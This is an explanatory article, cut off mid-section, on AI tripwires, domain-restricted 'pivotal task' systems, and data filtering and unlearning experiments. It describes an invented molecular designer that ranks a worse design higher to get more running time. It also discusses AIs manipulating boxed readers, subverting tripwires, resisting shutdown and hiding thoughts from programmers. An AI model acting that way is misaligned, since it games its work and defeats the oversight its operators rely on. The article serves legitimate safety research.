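# Tripwires and self-shutdown for limited AI systems that perform pivotal tasks

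## A limited AI, a decisive task and an automatic halt

In AI safety research, a tripwire is an automatic check that halts an AI system when a specified sign of danger appears. Some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have proposed pairing a tripwire with a narrow system. Developers would build an AI that far outperforms people in one technical field and keep it from thinking or acting outside it. They would use it for a single task that makes the world safer from later AI systems. If the system began to understand people, itself and its place in the world while doing this task, the tripwire would stop it before it could use that understanding, and the developers would investigate.

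The proposal's parts come mostly from writing since 2014 about AI systems much stronger than any that existed at the time, and they rest on argument rather than experiment. A limited AI is one that its developers deliberately keep from thinking or acting outside the domain its task needs. Domain restriction is any method of doing this. Developers most want to prevent strategic awareness, which is a model of the wider world that the system can use to plan. Such a model includes people, institutions, the system itself and what power over them would achieve.

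### The pivotal task

A pivotal task is a limited task whose completion would greatly and lastingly reduce the danger from later AI systems. It is usually called a "pivotal act" in the literature. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment theory whose main contributor was the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Until November 2021, the entry also counted disasters as pivotal, such as a hostile AI taking over the universe. It now uses the word only for good outcomes and calls the bad ones existential catastrophes, but older texts may use "pivotal" in the earlier sense.

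The standard examples of pivotal tasks are drastic. One is enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are qualitatively smarter than anyone alive now. Another is preventing hostile superintelligences from arising, preferably for a limited time and with tolerable collateral damage. Arbital's most detailed example is uploading, which means scanning human brains and running them as software. Suppose a limited AI designs the scanner, and its operators use it to upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. Each researcher would do a year of work in about 53 minutes. They might still fail to solve the alignment problem, but they would have decades or centuries of research time instead of having to race everyone else.

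Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market are not pivotal, because none of them would change the danger from later AI. A world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies is a borderline case. Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up, with red aces for good superintelligences and black aces for bad ones. An action that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. One that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, because it leaves the overall situation largely the same.

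The definition is strict because almost any research can be linked to a safer future by a long enough chain of reasoning, and a loose definition would let every project through. The strictness also exposes the central difficulty of limited AI, which is finding a task big enough to matter yet narrow enough that a system built for it alone is much safer than a general one. Safety alone is easy to achieve, since even a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is perfectly safe. A sealed system that outputs only machine-checkable proofs of theorems its users picked beforehand is very nearly as safe, but nobody has found a way to save the world by learning that those theorems are provable. Arbital concedes that a suitable task is hard to find, because most interesting tasks seem to call for general cognitive ability.

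Whether anyone should attempt such a task is a separate dispute. The essay *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, for instance, accepts that a large change of course is needed but objects to getting all of it from a single person, institution or AI system.

### Orders instead of open-ended goals

The kind of system that could carry out a pivotal task is called a task-directed AGI (artificial general intelligence). An AGI has at least roughly the human breadth of ability, and a task-directed one follows a series of human orders, each of limited scope. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a system a "genie" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Its opposite is the "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own.

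The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, carries a case for the genie that was originally Arbital's. It gives four reasons for thinking a genie easier to make safe than a sovereign. First, people are still around while a genie works, so it can ask them questions before and during the task, provided it recognises that something is ambiguous. Second, a genie can be weaker, because it needs only enough power for the job, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Third, a finished task takes up a bounded region of space and time and a bounded amount of effort, although this holds only if the system does not go on preferring a slightly more finished state for ever. Fourth, explaining "cure cancer" to a machine, with the understanding that it must not kill the patients, is hard, but it is probably easier than completely describing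 everything people value.

These arguments are about relative difficulty. According to the entry, building a genie might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The entry also lists a disadvantage of genies, which is that their users face a continuing temptation to misuse them, whereas the makers of a sovereign are tempted mainly while they are building it.

The argument from limited power is the most important one for a tripwire. A sovereign has to understand people to act sensibly on their behalf, so an alarm that reacted to such understanding would go off constantly. But if a system needs to understand only chemistry and a model of its operators turns up inside it, something has gone wrong, or at least something has happened that nobody planned. The Alignment Forum's list of genie types includes the "behaviorist genie", which by definition understands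 the material world very well but models human minds barely or not at all.

### What a tripwire adds to a weaker system

Bostrom divided the ways of controlling a superintelligent system into motivation selection, which shapes the system's goals, and capability control, which limits what it can do. He listed four main methods of capability control: boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires. John Danaher, a legal philosopher, reviewed these methods in a commentary on the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

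Boxing restricts the system's contact with the outside world. Physical boxing removes robot arms and other devices, and puts the computer in a metal cage to block radio signals, which it might be able to generate by moving electrons around in its circuits. Informational boxing limits what the system can communicate, in the extreme case to printing "yes" or "no" on a teletype. Someone must still read the answers, and a clever system might manipulate that person.

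Incentive methods set up the AI's environment so that it gains more by cooperating. In Bostrom's most precise version, the AI values secret strings of numbers, which its operators hand out at a steady rate and destroy if it tries to seize them. The first string is worth 99% of all the utility the AI can ever get, the next is worth 99% of what remains, and so on, so the AI has almost nothing to gain from long-range plotting. The scheme assumes that the AI trusts its operators to deliver the strings and that the operators can tell good work from bad.

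Stunting weakens the system itself by giving it slow hardware, little memory or limited data. Bostrom saw a dilemma in this, because too much stunting leaves the AI as ordinary dumb software, while too little may let it find a way around its handicaps. Restricting data has a further weakness, since even facts about peptide chemistry carry indirect information about whoever collected them, and a powerful enough mind might infer a great deal from that.

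A tripwire tests the system and shuts it down if the test finds a problem. Danaher describes three types. Behavioural tripwires detect attempts to break out of the box, such as an attempted radio transmission. Ability tripwires test the system regularly and react when a skill improves too quickly or comes too near a dangerous level. Content tripwires monitor the system's internal processing, for example for a change in how it represents its final values. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, points out that the test can run without the system's knowledge. Developers may also add "honey pots", bait that only a misbehaving system would take.

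Stunting requires designers to decide in advance how much to limit the system and hope they judged correctly. A tripwire checks that judgment while the system runs. This eases the dilemma somewhat, because developers who will learn when a restriction has failed can restrict the system a little less. The dilemma remains, however, because an advanced AI might subvert a tripwire in a way nobody anticipated. Danaher also reports Bostrom's worry that impatient developers could undermine the arrangement if it kept interrupting their work.

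*Superintelligence 13* raises the broader complaint that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence. While one laboratory keeps its system limited and monitored, a less careful laboratory can build an unconstrained one and overtake it. The guide suggests that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI might at least help people reach a more stable situation. The pivotal task proposal is a specific version of that reply. The controls need to hold only until the task is done, and the task is supposed to address the risk from the less careful laboratory.

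### Directing, limiting and opposing

Bostrom's list groups methods by what they restrict. In Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, Yudkowsky instead distinguishes safety measures by whether they depend on the AI's cooperation. His example is an AI that suddenly gets full access to the Internet.

A directed AI with Internet access uses it to do good, because it wants to do good and understands well enough which actions would. A limited AI leaves the connection alone because its programmers have not approved the Internet as a subject for it to think about. Developers who rely on opposition try to stop an AI that would do harm if it could. They disconnect the machine from the network and put its processors in a metal cage, in case it learns to imitate a mobile-phone signal by reading and writing its memory in a certain pattern.

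Arbital says the main design should rest on direction and limitation alone. Developers should plan as though the AI will get Internet access "on some random Tuesday", and should never knowingly run a search for ways to hurt them while relying on a barrier to make it fail. A shutdown button, for example, could be handled by either method. With direction, the AI wants the button to exist and to reflect its operators' decision, does not try to influence that decision either way, and wants pressing the button to cause an orderly suspension and nothing more. With limitation, the AI never thinks about the button at all. In either case, developers may also install a big red lever that cuts the electricity, as long as they do not rely on it.

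A tripwire automates that lever. The proposal relies first on limiting the system, and the tripwire is the fallback if limitation fails. The tripwire is technically a form of opposition, since it is meant to work whatever the system's goals are, but it has less to oppose if it triggers early. A system that has only just started to represent its operators has no plan for avoiding a halt, though it may well have one a week later.

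### An invented example: the molecular designer

A laboratory might build an AI to design molecular machinery (pumps, bearings and gripping tips a few nanometres across), from which its engineers could build the brain scanner in Arbital's example. This AI, the molecular designer, should know chemistry and the related physics but nothing about its operators. It doesn't need to know that the laboratory exists, that the laboratory has competitors, or that it is itself a program somebody can switch off.

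The developers first restrict the system. They train it on molecular structures and reaction data with names, dates and commentary removed, and they don't connect it to any network. They phrase each order as a chemistry problem, such as finding a structure that binds a particular ion, releases it at a particular voltage and survives at body temperature. The system outputs its designs as lists of atoms and coordinates.

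Then comes the check. A separate program, out of the designer's reach, samples its internal state at short intervals and looks for anything that stands for a person, an institution or the system itself. (Whether any program could do this reliably is a large question. For the example, suppose that it can.)

One day the laboratory orders a pump, and the designer finds two that would work. It ranks the slightly worse one higher, and the monitoring program detects that the ranking depends on a prediction that the worse pump will bring a follow-up order, and so more running time for the designer. To make that prediction, the designer must have at least a crude representation of somebody who places orders. The alarm goes off, even though nobody has been harmed and an engineer looking at the pump would see nothing odd.

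The system then halts without a human decision. Its state is saved to disk, its processors stop, and the laboratory holds back every design delivered since the last check that found no problem.

The investigation may find that the cleaning missed a comment field full of chemists' names, and that the monitoring program wrongly flagged a stray association as a model of a customer. That would count towards the false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases in which a tripwire fires. Or the designer may have worked out from the pattern of orders that someone is choosing them. In that case cleaner data will not help much, and the laboratory has to ask whether it can use the system at all. The tripwire achieves nothing if the laboratory deletes the alarm from the log and restarts the system.

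In one variant, the system halts itself. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it became able to reach its own off-button, it would press it and reveal the new ability.

AI companies have begun to build cruder systems of this kind. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI has an AI monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. The staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would make the system a full tripwire. However, the monitor looks for an agent that seems to be doing something dangerous, whereas the molecular designer's tripwire is triggered by what the system understands, which may not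 yet have led to any dangerous act.

### The other meaning of the word

Alignment Forum's *Tripwire* defines a tripwire generally as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment in an advanced AI and shuts it down automatically. The molecular designer's tripwire is a little broader, since it would also halt a system that understood its operators and wished them well.

In AI policy, a tripwire is instead a level of capability that triggers a prior commitment. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes commitments that if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay development or deployment if necessary. Its candidate tripwires include the ability to talk a non-expert through producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, and the ability to automate AI research itself. Each capability must be connected to a plausible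 threat with very high damage potential, for instance a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion. If testers find that a model has crossed the line, the company has to improve its security or postpone a release, but the model doesn't have to shut down.

The two kinds of tripwire can give opposite results for the same system. An AI that is excellent at designing molecules might cross Karnofsky's threshold for chemical weapons if outsiders could get advice from it, but if it never thought about humans, its internal tripwire would correctly not trigger. An AI that was mediocre at chemistry but had worked out who its operators were would trigger the internal tripwire, yet could stay below every threshold on Karnofsky's list. Bostrom's ability tripwires are closest to the policy sense because they also measure skill, but they act on the running system.

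## Keeping an AI system inside one domain

The molecular designer was supposed to have extensive knowledge of chemistry and none about the people who run it. Nobody has built such a system at the level of ability the proposal needs. Theorists have sketched a few designs, most in only a page or two, but nobody has implemented them. Machine-learning researchers have experimented with keeping one subject out of a language model, or removing it after training. These experiments give quantitative results, but the subject is usually hazardous biology, which is much easier to separate from the rest of human knowledge than knowledge about people is.

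### The behaviorist genie

The behaviorist genie is the fullest of the theoretical designs. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines it as a system that may model minds only through a class of models its developers have approved in advance. The name refers to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, whose members avoided talking about what goes on inside a person's head. Developers might let such a system use the rule that a laboratory which receives a working pump tends to order another, but they would not let it model what the laboratory's director will believe after reading a certain sentence.

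The restriction has five aims:

- (a) The system should not commit "mindcrime" when it models humans. Mindcrime is Bostrom's word for mistreating a simulated being that is detailed enough to have experiences of its own.
- (b) It should not model distant superintelligences or alien civilisations.
- (c) It should not manipulate its programmers.
- (d) It should not commit mindcrime in its own internal processes, for instance by running a subprogram that amounts to a person.
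- (e) Self-improvement should be somewhat harder for it to reach.

Aims (c) and (e) matter most for a tripwire, because strategic awareness would make manipulation and self-improvement possible. The two mindcrime aims are moral, and they would hold even if the system endangered nobody outside it.

Arbital describes two ways of building a behaviorist genie. In the detect-and-reroute design, the system may be able to modify itself, and an internal check examines each hypothesis it forms about whatever it is studying. If a hypothesis is a model of a mind, or is about to become one, the system has to drop it and use a model from the approved class instead.

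Nearly all the difficulty is in the check, which needs what Arbital calls a nonperson predicate, a test that certifies a computation as not being a person. The test has to cover every hypothesis the system could form and leave no loopholes, yet pass enough harmless computations for the system to do its work. Developers need a similar test for every subprogram and every change the system makes to itself. They also need to recognise indirect cases, since a system that predicts a city's electricity use is modelling people even if it has no category for them. The system must also keep the restriction when it rewrites its own code. Ignoring distant civilisations may be easier, because nobody has observed any aliens and leaving them out should not damage the rest of the system's picture of the world.

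The entry offers no method for meeting these requirements. The genie design is close to a tripwire, which needs the same check and differs only in halting the system instead of rerouting the thought. Developers who could detect and reroute every attempt would hardly need a tripwire. If their check catches only most attempts, halting at the first one it detects seems wiser, because it has probably missed others.

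### Known algorithms and approved topics

The second design is a known-algorithm, non-self-improving AI. Its developers know what every part of it computes and have shaped its abilities by hand so that it never becomes good at modelling people. Because each component works with a limited class of models, the developers don't have to search an open-ended space of hypotheses for hidden minds. They mainly have to stop the system from building a model of a human outside those components, for example in a new program it writes.

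One way to keep an AI system inside one domain is to restrict it to a list of approved topics. Human monitors identify each new subject before the system thinks about it and decide whether to add it to the list. If they never approve "strategies for influencing programmers" or "what distant superintelligences want", the list might provide most of the restriction needed, provided the system never bypasses it, even by accident.

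Arbital also describes a case where this fails, in which a system tries once a second to open a new domain for modelling humans and a person checks each attempt. That makes 86,400 requests a day. If each review takes five minutes, 300 reviewers have to be working at any moment, or 900 people in three shifts. Even if they make only one mistake in 100,000 decisions, they will make about six mistakes a week.

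A laboratory could reduce its reviewers' work, but each way of doing so weakens the check. If it approved broader topics, such as everything to do with pumps, the reviewers would no longer see what the system does inside a topic. If it used a program to make the approvals, the program would have to recognise a model of a person reliably, which is the detection problem again. Receiving tens of thousands of yes-or-no answers a day would also give the system a large set of data about the people who answer, when it was supposed to know nothing about people.

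With a tripwire, though, this queue should never form. A limited AI that keeps trying to model humans has already failed, and the sensible response is to halt it at the first request. Approving topics by hand looks more workable for ordinary technical subjects, in a slow system that needs only a few new ones a week, but a system that slow might not be able to finish a pivotal task.

### Thinking about one thing at a time

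Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2022 with a list of principles for a "Bounded Thing", a system that carries out one task or kind of task without destroying the world. He explained in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* that he was writing the list in one afternoon for a novel he was co-writing online. Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In the novel, a civilisation called dath ilan works out how to build a limited AI so that it could build one quickly in an emergency. A reader reposted the text as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. The principles are design aims from a work of fiction and aren't supported by mathematics or tests, although Yudkowsky had written up some of them more seriously elsewhere.

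Four of them concern domain restriction. Under "domaining", the system works out only what it needs to know for its task and runs most of its searches inside one domain at a time, because many of the threats come from reasoning across domains. In Yudkowsky's example, which is close to the molecular designer, a system should not be reasoning about its operators while it is trying to "figure out how to build a molecular manipulator-head". "Whitelisting" means that every boundary should list what is inside it instead of what to keep out. "Behaviorism" forbids modelling other minds "in predictively-accurate detail". "Operator-looping" has the operators do vital pieces of the thinking wherever they can.

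Domaining is a weaker restriction than behaviorism, and it changes what a tripwire has to detect. In a behaviorist genie, the alarm should go off if a detailed model of a person exists anywhere in the system. A system that keeps its domains apart is allowed a crude model of its operators for a legitimate purpose, such as interpreting their orders, and the alarm should go off only if that model influences a search where it doesn't belong. In the earlier example, the designer ranked a worse pump higher because it expected a follow-up order. That expectation might be harmless in a part of the system that schedules work, but it should not have affected a comparison of two pumps. To catch the error, a monitor has to trace how one part of the system affects another. This is probably harder than searching for a concept, though it might cause fewer false alarms.

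Yudkowsky also explains why it would be best for the system not to model minds at all. It might start to consider the chance that hostile aliens have put it in a box and will punish it unless it designs its solution to influence its operators in a certain way. It might then do what it thinks the aliens want. Several of his other principles should also prevent this, but a system that never models other minds would not imagine the threat at all.

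### The case against human models

Most alignment research instead tries to teach AI systems what people want. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave reasons for caution about this. By a human model they mean any model of human preferences, or of how people judge things, that a system learns from human behaviour or approval.

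Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is about audits. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and its developers first test it on invented cities, where its designs look reasonable. If the AI knows nothing about human judgment, a design that looks good is fairly strong evidence of a good design, because the AI could not have aimed to make it look good. If the AI has learned what people approve of, the test is weaker evidence, since the AI may have optimised for approval where approval and quality differ. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the material, in which case a higher score is weaker evidence of what the student knows.

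The engineers can therefore rely on their own inspection of a pump only while the molecular designer has no model of them. So a tripwire is useful even if the system never turns hostile, because the laboratory would also learn from an alarm that its inspections have become less reliable.

Leaving out human models doesn't fully protect an audit. When developers reject a flawed design, debug the system and run it again, they select for versions whose flaws they fail to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its judges, but it would apply to a laboratory that restarted its AI designer after every alarm.

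They also argue that bugs do less damage in an AI that knows little about people. If a programming error reverses the sign of an AI's objective, it is better for the objective to be about puzzles than about human preferences. An AI that wants to hide something can do so more effectively if it has a good psychological model of its observers. And if an AI encodes people's values accurately, outsiders can control it by threatening those values. On this view, restricting an AI to one domain may not change the number of failures, but it makes the very worst outcomes less likely because they require information about people.

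Kumar and Garrabrant do not call these arguments decisive. They conclude that developers should decide early whether to model humans, because it is best done either very well or not at all. A limited AI that has accidentally learned a crude model of its operators falls between these two options, and a tripwire is meant to detect roughly this state.

### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger turned the idea into a training plan called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model purely on abstract science, engineering and mathematics problems. During training, they would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to make sure it is not reasoning about anything beyond those problems.

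Hubinger thought that even the best possible STEM AIs would likely have instrumental goals that conflict with people's interests, but he hoped that restricting them to a sandbox would keep those goals from ever becoming relevant. However, a model that reasons only about its sandbox could still create another model that reasons about things outside it. Developers would therefore have to prevent the system from containing any optimisers of its own, or ensure that any it did contain had goals limited to the immediate step. He thought either condition might be easier to enforce if the system did not model humans, since modelling an agent makes a system more likely to become agent-like itself. Kumar and Garrabrant made the same point but considered the added risk small.

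A STEM AI also can't help align later systems, because aligning an AI with people requires thinking about people. It might produce powerful technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without making it safer. Hubinger suggested steering the system towards technologies that could help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation, but doubted how well that would work. The brain scanner in Arbital's uploading example is such a technology, so the molecular designer is in effect a STEM AI with a tripwire.

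### Keeping a subject out by filtering the data

Building an AI system that stays inside one domain depends partly on being able to keep a chosen subject out of a neural network. Most experiments on this come from research on misuse, which is concerned with people getting dangerous knowledge out of a model. The most direct method is to remove the subject from the training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a network), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To keep the models from learning information related to biological weapons, they used another language model to extract a list of relevant terms from 24,453 papers, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. The stronger of their two filters deleted every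 flagged document, about 8.4% of the main training set. The weaker filter did the same for the main training set, but in the short final phase of training it passed flagged documents to a second program, which kept those it classified as harmless.

The filtered models scored about the same as random guessing when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where a model can sometimes find the right answer without knowing the subject. For example, always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

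The team then trained the models for another 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the missing material, and the filtered models still resisted learning it. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text brought back none of the knowledge. The Wikipedia result is more relevant to a limited AI because it involves no attacker, only a laboratory that keeps training its own system on harmless material.

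But the filtered models could use the missing knowledge once they were given it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the models did well when shown the relevant abstract. Filtering had left their general ability to read and reason intact. A limited AI could likewise know nothing about its operators after training and still use whatever an order reveals about them. The parallel isn't exact, since the filtered models had read plenty of general English and some biology, and a system trained only on molecular structures might lack the concepts to understand a hint.

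### Taking a subject out afterwards

Unlearning methods try to remove a subject from a trained model. One common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), retrains the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces meaningless internal activity, while other text produces roughly the same activity as before. RMU takes little compute and often leaves general ability almost unchanged, but the knowledge tends to come back. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small model that had unlearned biology with RMU returned to its original level after 50 steps of retraining on a mix that included biology. A model that had never seen articles classed as biology needed 325 steps.

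A third approach is to let the network learn the subject in a region that developers can later remove. A neural network learns by computing a gradient for each example and using it to adjust every parameter. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to mask these gradients according to the data, so that examples of one kind adjust only one region of the network. The developers delete that region after training.

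Shilov and colleagues refined the method and tested it on a model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parts. For some of the other articles, the team switched the reserved parts off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. Training on the remaining text updated the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero.

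For any given level of performance on other subjects, the resulting model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, even when a strict filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Relearning biology took 350 steps, the same as after strict filtering. The method slowed training by about 6%.

The method also worked well despite labelling mistakes, which matters for any subject whose traces are hard to find. In a separate test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, so 144 million tokens of it went into training without masking. The parts of the network that remained learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of that amount. Once the reserved region had begun to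 specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed that region too. The leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The team notes that these models are tiny, and the test measured prediction error rather than dangerous abilities. The team also expects that a model treated this way will use the missing knowledge if someone supplies it in context, as filtered models do.

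Two papers from 2026 apply the approach at larger scales. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) adds removable modules during the original training and reports that the effect of removing them stays close to that of data filtering as models grow. One training run can then replace the separate runs needed to produce many filtered models.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses mixture-of-experts models that other developers had already trained. These models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In each layer, the team copied the eight experts to which the router sent biology text most often relative to general text. They then trained the model so that biology text changed only the copies and general text changed only the originals. Finally, they deleted the copies and cleaned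 up what was left with a light round of RMU.

They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons on which guessing scores 25%. Then they trained every model on another 250 million tokens of ordinary data with the life sciences removed.

| WMDP-Bio score (%) | Original model | RMU alone | RMU alone, after more training | Removable experts | Removable experts, after more training |
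|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2 | 44.1 | 78.3 | 32.4 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 37.4 | 82.0 | 29.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9 | 29.2 | 60.8 | 33.6 | 41.3 |

The comparison favours removable experts, with two qualifications. First, Jin and colleagues put the biology experts back before the additional training and deleted them again afterwards, so those experts could absorb whatever biology the model relearned. A laboratory can do this with its own system, but the figures don't measure how much biology the model would relearn if somebody retrained it without the experts. Second, deleting the experts from Intern-S2 only lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the rest of the drop came from the RMU clean-up. This model regained more knowledge than the other two, as one would expect if much of the drop came from unlearning.

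Performance fell mostly in neighbouring subjects. Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, dropped from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57–75% of the decrease, although they make up 15% of the questions.

These measurements have limited relevance to domain restriction. They show that developers can keep a well-marked subject out of a language model with moderate drawbacks, and that keeping it out from the start, or in a separate part of the model, lasts better than suppressing it later. But biology was under 4% of Wikipedia and is closely related to only a few other sciences. Wikipedia's classifier sorts all articles under Culture, Geography, History and Society, or STEM, and the first three are largely about people, the things they have made and the places where they live. Developers who tried to keep knowledge of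 people out of a language model would have to discard most of the text, and everything left would be on a closely related subject. The kind of limited AI proposed would probably have to start from data that did not come from prose.

### Traces of people in chemistry data

The molecular designer starts from such data, but Bostrom's worry about peptide chemistry still applies to it. Kumar and Garrabrant point out more generally that even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who designed them. The invented example helps show how much of a problem this is, because papers, instruments and orders leave different kinds of traces.

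Chemists have studied molecules that might make good drugs or dyes far more thoroughly than others, and they publish successes more often than failures. An AI system that learned which molecules appear in chemistry papers would therefore learn something about what chemists want, although it need not represent this as anyone's wish.

Instruments make consistent errors. One machine rounds to two decimal places, another can't measure below a certain concentration, and a third always reads slightly high. A designer trained to predict recorded values will do better if it learns that some records share the same error. Learning this gives it a crude model of the machine, but it would gain little or nothing from also modeling the machine's owner.

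The orders are the most serious source of information about the world outside the designer's domain. From an order for a pump that works at 37 degrees Celsius, the designer can infer something about where the pump will go, and from a series of orders it can infer the project they serve. If the laboratory also trains the designer on its engineers' ratings, predicting the engineers directly improves the designer's score. No filter can remove this information, because it is part of the task. The designer also receives it in context, and the models in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment could use knowledge given to them in context that they had never learned.

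The laboratory can still reduce all three. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual environment is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Similarly, the laboratory could generate molecules at random and calculate their properties. This would remove the instruments and most of the chemists' preferences, though someone would still have to choose the method of calculation. A computed score, such as how tightly a molecule binds an ion, can replace the engineers' ratings. One of Yudkowsky's 2022 principles is to use a separate copy of the system for each stage of a job where possible. A fresh copy that receives a single order and then stops can't learn from the sequence of orders.

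A few hints about people remain after these restrictions. For example, a specified temperature of 37 degrees hints at the human body, but a system can design for that temperature without considering why it was chosen. Domain restriction can therefore guarantee only that a system has little information about people and no reason to piece it together. A capable enough system might do so anyway, depending on how narrow training generalises. A tripwire has to tolerate these hints, because one that fires at every trace of human activity in the system's internal state will fire at the first rounded measurement. The threshold has to lie somewhere between a trace of people and a model of them, and nobody has yet said exactly where.

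### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in a comment on Arbital's page that even a restriction that worked might not be worth having. He could imagine the behaviorist genie becoming relevant one day, but he thought it unlikely enough to set aside while more urgent problems remained.

One of his reasons was that the restriction would make the AI much less effective. He wrote that it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss for the sake of safety. They would have to be a very well-coordinated group that had taken over the world, or live in a world that had become very well coordinated. In either case, all reasonable approaches to controlling AI would have to have failed first. His other reason was that the restriction hardly makes the problem easier. He found it hard to imagine developers who could more or less control an AI but ran into trouble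 once it started thinking about people. If that happened, he thought, it would be a sign of something deeply wrong that would probably cause harm anyway.

The pivotal task proposal partly answers Christiano's argument about efficacy, which is strongest against a restricted system that has to compete with unrestricted ones in general use. The molecular designer has only one job, and its ignorance of history and psychology doesn't matter if the job doesn't require them. Its developers have to be ahead of their competitors for as long as the job takes, which is demanding but less so than world coordination. The reply fails if no suitable task exists, and Arbital concedes that limiting an AI's understanding of minds would rule out many obvious ways to make progress on alignment.

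Defenders can accept much of his second point. Arbital's entry already says that a behaviorist genie would need most of the theory of safe genies and corrigibility, so the restriction was never meant to replace the rest of alignment. They can also agree that a system which becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people has something deeply wrong with it. They can answer that this is why they want to detect such thoughts, which may reveal the fault in a system that was supposed to know only chemistry before it has done any harm.

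This answer instead uses domain restriction to make the system easier to monitor. The restriction may also make the worst failures less likely, for the reasons Kumar and Garrabrant gave, but it doesn't make an unsafe system safe. Christiano's objection therefore still holds against relying on the restriction alone, and the value of the alternative depends on whether the alarm works.

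## How a narrow system could become strategically aware

Designers of a tripwire must decide what should trigger it, and "a model of people" is too loose a criterion. Carlsmith's (2021) Open Philanthropy report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines strategic awareness more precisely. A planning system is strategically aware if the models it uses to plan are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real world.

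Carlsmith stresses that strategic awareness comes in degrees. Roughly, a strategically aware system could predict, about as well as people can, both what would happen if it had more computing power and what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. The Go program AlphaGo does not qualify, because its model of the world covers only the board. Carlsmith thought the self-driving cars of 2021 did not qualify either.

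The system must also use the model. A language model might have gained an excellent understanding of politics from its training text, but on Carlsmith's definition it is strategically aware only if it uses that understanding when it makes its own plans. Writing a business plan on request is not enough, because the system is not choosing its output to promote an objective it has. The looser usage requires only that a system be able to plan with such a model.

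Carlsmith refers to a closely related idea of Yudkowsky's. In Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, the system comes to understand that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, that its programmers are agents it can model, and that the complicated world around it can affect its goals. The entry treats this understanding as a threshold. According to the entry, an AI that knows it will stop acting when the computer is switched off can be expected to look for a way to prevent that, unless its designers have already solved the problem. Once it also models the programmers as having beliefs, it can look for ways to keep them from believing they should switch it off. As a backup, the entry suggests a system for detecting the AI's first intention to hide its thoughts from the programmers, which is very close to a tripwire.

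*Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that developers probably need not worry about an AI defending its off-switch until it knows that it has one and that pressing it would keep the AI from achieving its other goals. This claim rests on argument rather than measurement, and it dates from a time when, according to Arbital, machine-learning systems seemed nowhere near able to reason about the big picture. Measurements on recent language models show that part of that judgment is out of date.

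### Information, reasoning and planning

Carlsmith's definition combines three conditions that a system can meet separately: it has information about people and its own position, it can reason with that information, and it actually uses it to plan. A tripwire could test for any of the three, and the alarms might go off at very different times. Suppose the laboratory trains the molecular designer for 30 days and then starts sending it orders.

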